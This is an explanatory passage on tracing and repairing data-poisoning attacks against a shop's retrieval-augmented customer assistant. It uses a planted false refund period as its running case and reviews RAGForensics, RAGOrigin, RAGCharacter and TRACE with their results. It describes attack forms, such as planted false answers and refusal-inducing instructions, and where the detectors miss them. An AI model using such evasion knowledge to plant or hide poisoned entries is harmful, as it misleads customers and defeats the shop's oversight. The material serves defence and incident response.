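The lowered threshold keeps an answer found in only one passage, whether it is true or false. If the help page is the only genuine passage that gives a period and the attacker plants one that gives 6 days, two passages yield an answer, so the threshold is 0.4. Both periods are kept, and the defence offers no protection. Questions like this, for which few passages contain the answer, can't be certified and lower the certified accuracy.

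Filtering by validity interval would keep the old rule out of the vote, but not a planted rule with a recent date. Voting is also the wrong method for facts that the shop itself decides, such as refund periods and prices, because ten tickets that agree on a different refund period are no evidence against the page that sets it.

The assistant should take facts such as the shop's refund period from one designated page or database record and ignore every other source. The shop's protection then depends on the few accounts that can edit that source, so a second employee should approve every change to the refund period. Voting is more useful for questions that many independent sources cover, such as whether a coffee machine tends to leak.

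## Tracing a wrong answer to its entry and repairing the store

On 21 September 2026, a customer asks the shop's assistant, "How long do I have to get my money back?" Her parcel arrived on 1 September, so the 60-day rule gives her until 31 October. The assistant tells her the limit is 6 days and links to the help page. She reports the answer as wrong.

Two weeks earlier, someone with a stolen employee login had changed 60 to 6 on that page, and nobody reviewed the edit. The employee who receives the report doesn't know this yet, so as far as they can tell, the figure could have come from the page, another entry, a cached answer or the model's weights.

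### What the shop must have logged

To find the source, the employee first has to reproduce the answer. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a log designed for this. For every question it keeps the ranked list of retrieved entries, the passages that actually went into the context, the complete context, the answer, and each passage's position in the context. The shop's record might look like this:

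| Logged item | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and question | 21 September, 16:05, "How long do I have to get my money back?" |
| Retrieved entries, in order | refund-058 (help page "Returns", version 6), ticket-3391 |
| Context | The operator's instructions, both passages and the question, word for word |
| Model | Name, version and settings |
| Answer | "You have 6 days from delivery", citing refund-058 |

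The log should record the entry's version because pages change. If it held only the page's name, an employee who opened the page after a correction would find 60 days and might conclude that the customer had misread it. The log should also record the model's version, since a newer model may answer differently from the same context. Even the same model may give different answers, so the employee should replay the question several times. For a cached answer, the log should point to the record of the original answer, because the retriever didn't run the second time.

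### RAGForensics: judge, remove, search again

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a reported question and its wrong answer. Their system, RAGForensics, works in a loop:

1. The retriever finds the k entries closest to the question.
2. A language model reads each entry together with the question and the reported answer. It judges whether the entry pushes towards that answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore whether the answer is true.
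3. Software sets aside each entry that gets a "yes" and counts the others as clean.
4. The retriever searches again without the entries set aside. The loop ends when software has found k clean ones.

The second step doesn't involve checking whether anything is true, so the judge doesn't need the shop's refund period, which no outside model could be expected to have.

With k = 2, the first search returns the help page and ticket-3391, in which another customer complained, "Your assistant told me I only had 6 days." Both entries support the reported answer, so both get a "yes". The second search returns the packaging rule and the delivery times. Neither supports the answer, so the loop ends. The loop must search again after finding bad entries because an attacker may have planted more than the context holds. If the shop removed only the first two, the next two would take their place.

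Zhang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, using both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. Each question had five planted entries, and each combination of dataset and attack had 50 wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the entries. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

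The second figure, 2.7%, covers only the entries that the system examined. If each search stops after finding five genuine entries, the system wrongly flags about one genuine entry for every seven reports. Automatically deleting flagged entries would therefore slowly remove genuine ones from the store.

Removing the planted entries stopped the false answers almost completely, but it often didn't bring back the right ones:

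| Questions | Attacker's answer after removal | Right answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 52–56% |
| HotpotQA | 6–12% | 40–54% |
| MS MARCO | 0% | 80–84% |

Some of these questions may have been too hard for the system even before the attack. Zhang and colleagues then added a correct text for each question, marked it as the latest information and told the model to prefer marked texts. The share of right answers rose to between 96% and 100%. A high share was expected because the added texts contained the answers to the questions they asked, but the result shows that a repair usually has to add correct text as well as remove the planted text. The marker also needs protection, because an attacker who learned it could add it to a planted entry.

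### RAGOrigin: score the candidates and split them in two

The judge in RAGForensics reads the planted text, so that text can mislead it. Much the same team addressed this weakness in a second system, RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). RAGOrigin first narrows the store to a few candidates. It ranks all entries by similarity to the question, splits the list into groups of k, and has the model answer from one group at a time. A second model checks whether each answer matches the reported wrong answer. The search stops when half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce that answer.

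For example, with k = 5, if only the first group reproduces the wrong answer, the search stops after the second group with ten candidates. If the first three groups reproduce it, the search continues through three more and ends with 30 candidates. The candidates therefore include genuine entries for comparison.

Each candidate u then gets three scores:

- ES(u) is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the question.
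- SC(u) measures how well a language model can predict the words of the question after reading the entry. It is the average log-probability of the question's tokens.
- GC(u) is the average log-probability of the tokens in the wrong answer, after the model has read the entry and the question.

The three scores use different scales, so software standardises each one by subtracting the average over all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. The responsibility score is the mean of the standardised values:

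RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

Here are invented values for the refund case:

| Entry | ES | SC | GC | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help page, 6 days | 0.96 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1.03 |
| Ticket-3391 | 0.94 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.91 |
| Packaging rule | 0.64 | −2.4 | −3.0 | −0.78 |
| Delivery times | 0.36 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −1.15 |

RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering rather than a fixed threshold to split the scores into two groups, each centered on its own average, and labels the higher-scoring group poisoned. In the table, the split falls between 0.91 and −0.78.

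The scores require token probabilities, which a model accessed through an API may not provide, so a small open model computes them. Even a model with half a billion parameters worked about as well as the default, Llama 3.1 8B.

The main tests used nine types of attack on five question sets, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. Five of the types plant a false answer, and the other four make the system refuse to answer. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

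| Attacks | RAGForensics: false alarms | RAGForensics: missed | RAGOrigin: false alarms | RAGOrigin: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 4–5% | 0–1% | 0–3% | under 1% |
| Refusal | 0–2% | 61–80% | 0–1% | under 1% |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin perform about equally when the planted entries give a false refund period. They differ greatly when the entries tell the model to refuse to answer, because these instructions seem to mislead the judge in RAGForensics. Across the five question sets, refusal attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the entries flagged by RAGForensics were removed, compared with 0% for RAGOrigin. ContextCite and AttriBoT, which measure how much each passage contributed to an answer, classified only 53% to 76% of entries correctly.

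RAGOrigin also worked when users reworded the attacker's question, and when the team added ten relevant entries to the store between the wrong answer and the investigation. False alarms stayed at or below 3% in both tests. But the main tests planted five entries per question, enough to fill the context, so they give little evidence of how clearly the scores would separate one planted entry from nine genuine ones.

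Tracing takes seconds and costs little. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight graphics processors, and cost at most 0.04 cents in fees for the rented model. Zhang and colleagues describe RAGForensics as similar to RAGOrigin in time and cost. Another team measured 5 to 17 seconds for RAGForensics with small open models, so the time depends on the equipment and the model. An employee's review will cost the shop far more than the computation.

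### Tracing to a few characters

An entry can contain one false figure among several true sentences, and deleting it also deletes those sentences. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, looks for the smallest piece of text that matters. It works only on the logged context, not the whole store:

1. It hides the words of the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains them, and has the model answer again. If the wrong answer disappears, the search can stop.
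2. Otherwise, it hides up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
3. It does the same with up to five sentences in that passage, then with up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It repeatedly halves the best phrase for as long as hiding the shorter piece still works.

If the model still gives the wrong answer, RAGCharacter keeps that piece hidden and starts another round, up to a default maximum of three rounds. In the refund case, the first round hides the 6 on the help page, but the model can still take it from the ticket. The wrong answer stops only after the second round hides that copy too.

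Cui and Liu measure accuracy by dividing the number of characters in both the marked text and the planted text by the number in either. Marking "within 6 days" when only "6 days" is false scores 6/13, or 0.46. RAGCharacter's average score across four open models was 0.84 to 0.97 on Natural Questions and 0.74 to 0.93 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. The researchers' versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, adapted to mark short pieces of text, scored between 0.19 and 0.81.

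These scores are weaker evidence for the search than they seem. Cui and Liu usually score the wrong answer's own words, which the software finds by matching, rather than the piece it finds by hiding text. The test also covers only cases where the model gave a planted answer. GPT-5-mini, the newest model they tested, did this for 3% to 10% of questions and declined to answer 88% to 97%.

### Tracing before the answer

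Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for planted entries without waiting for a report. Their system, TRACE, takes the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and calculates how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model's probability of writing it:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the passage, y is the phrase, and the gradient ∇ measures how the log-probability would respond to a small change in the embedding of token xᵢ. TRACE keeps the most influential words in each passage and looks for any that recur across several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring word in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

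At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks with nearly all of the six models tested. A balanced setting detected more than 80% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. TRACE took about 1 to 9 seconds per question, which was faster than RAGForensics.

TRACE can't distinguish coordinated false passages from several sources that agree on the truth. Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 sets of genuine passages, each with at least three that supported the right answer, and it raised false alarms in 39% of the tests. The shop's help page, manual and order emails might look suspicious because they all correctly give 60 days. TRACE can also miss a single planted entry because the entry's words don't recur. It needs the model's gradients, so the shop couldn't use it with a rented model.

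### When tracing blames the wrong entry

RAGOrigin always divides the candidate entries into two groups, so it flags at least one entry even if the error came from the model's weights. Its developers therefore also ask the model the question without giving it any entries. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without an attack.

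That figure doesn't show how often the check would miss a real attack. In the refund case, the model without entries answers "30 days", so its weights don't explain the 6. But if the intruder had changed the period to 30 days, the check would have attributed the error to the model and left the false page in place. RAGForensics has a similar problem, because it removes the flagged entries, runs the question again and attributes the error to the model if it persists. The shop can tell whether the model or the entries caused the error by changing the refund period in the entries and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

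Sometimes two entries combine to cause an error. Suppose one correctly gives 14 days for returning sale items, and an outdated one lists a kettle as on sale. Together they produce a wrong answer about the kettle. A judge that checks each entry separately may flag the correct rule, which contains "14 days", and miss the outdated entry. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% when tested on pairs of planted entries that mislead only together. However, each of those entries began with the targeted question, which ordinary entries don't, and this probably kept its similarity scores high.

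Neither system tests whether someone planted an entry. If the assistant answers "30 days" from the old help page, both would label that page poisoned, although it was correct until May. The complaint in ticket-3391 is also honest. The label means only that an entry supports the reported answer, so the employee needs the provenance record to tell whether the entry is a lie, an outdated rule or a quotation.

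If a competitor falsely reports the correct answer "60 days" as wrong, tracing will correctly find the pages that produced it, and automatic removal will delete the true rule. The shop can use the log to confirm that the assistant gave the answer, but not that the answer was wrong. Both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin rely on honest reports, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify the result. For the refund period, that person should be whoever sets the policy.

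### Repairing the refund page

Most of the experiments end with removing entries and asking the same questions again. The shop has to do more than that, and no experiment has yet shown how well a complete repair like this one works.

Once the head of customer service confirms that the period is 60 days, the employee quarantines the help-page passage and the ticket, keeping their text and records as evidence. Until the page is corrected, a temporary entry tells the assistant to pass refund questions to staff.

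The employee then compares the versions of the page:

| Version | Date | Account | Refund period | Return address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 June | Ortiz | 60 days | Old |
| 5 | 7 September | Stolen login | 6 days | Old |
| 6 | 15 September | Ortiz | 6 days | New |

Restoring version 4 would bring back the old return address, and customers would send parcels to the wrong place. Ortiz instead copies only the refund period from version 4 into the text of version 6. A second employee approves the result as version 7. The software then replaces the passages and their derived copies in the order described earlier.

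The false entry also needs different dates from a stale one. If Ortiz gave it a validity interval from 7 to 21 September, a customer who later asked about a request made on 10 September would get "6 days" again. The 6-day rule was never true, so Ortiz should mark it void for every date and keep the 60-day rule's start date of 1 June. The history of what the store contained stays unchanged.

The shop also blocks the stolen login and searches the provenance records for other changes made with it. Correcting only the reported answer could leave other false entries in place that no customer has noticed yet.

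Next, the employee asks the original question and many rewordings of it, including "Am I too late to send this back after three weeks?" If one wording in ten still produced the error, a test with 20 wordings would miss it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a test with 30 would miss it 4% of the time. The test should also cover the new return address and questions whose answers should stay the same, such as the delivery time.

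### Finding and telling the customers

The employee can now find other customers who may have received the false rule by searching the log for every answer whose context contained the false passage or the ticket. Searching for the words "6 days" would be easier, but it would miss a reply such as "Sorry, it's too late to return this order."

The list will also include people who asked only about the return address. To separate them, software can replay each logged question with the corrected passage and compare the new answer with the original. If the refund period or decision differs, the customer needs a correction. An employee should check the unclear cases.

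This search works only if the log goes back to 7 September. A shop that deletes its logs after a week would protect customers' privacy better but lose the records of the first wrong answers. It could keep a smaller record containing the entry identifiers, the answer and a way to contact the customer for longer.

The notice should state what the assistant said, give the correct rule and explain how to claim. The shop should first write to customers the assistant refused, because some of their deadlines have already passed. For a parcel delivered on 20 July, the 60 days ended on 18 September. If the assistant refused that customer on 10 September, the shop should treat the claim as made that day. The shop can't write to people who asked without logging in, so it should also post the correction on the help page.
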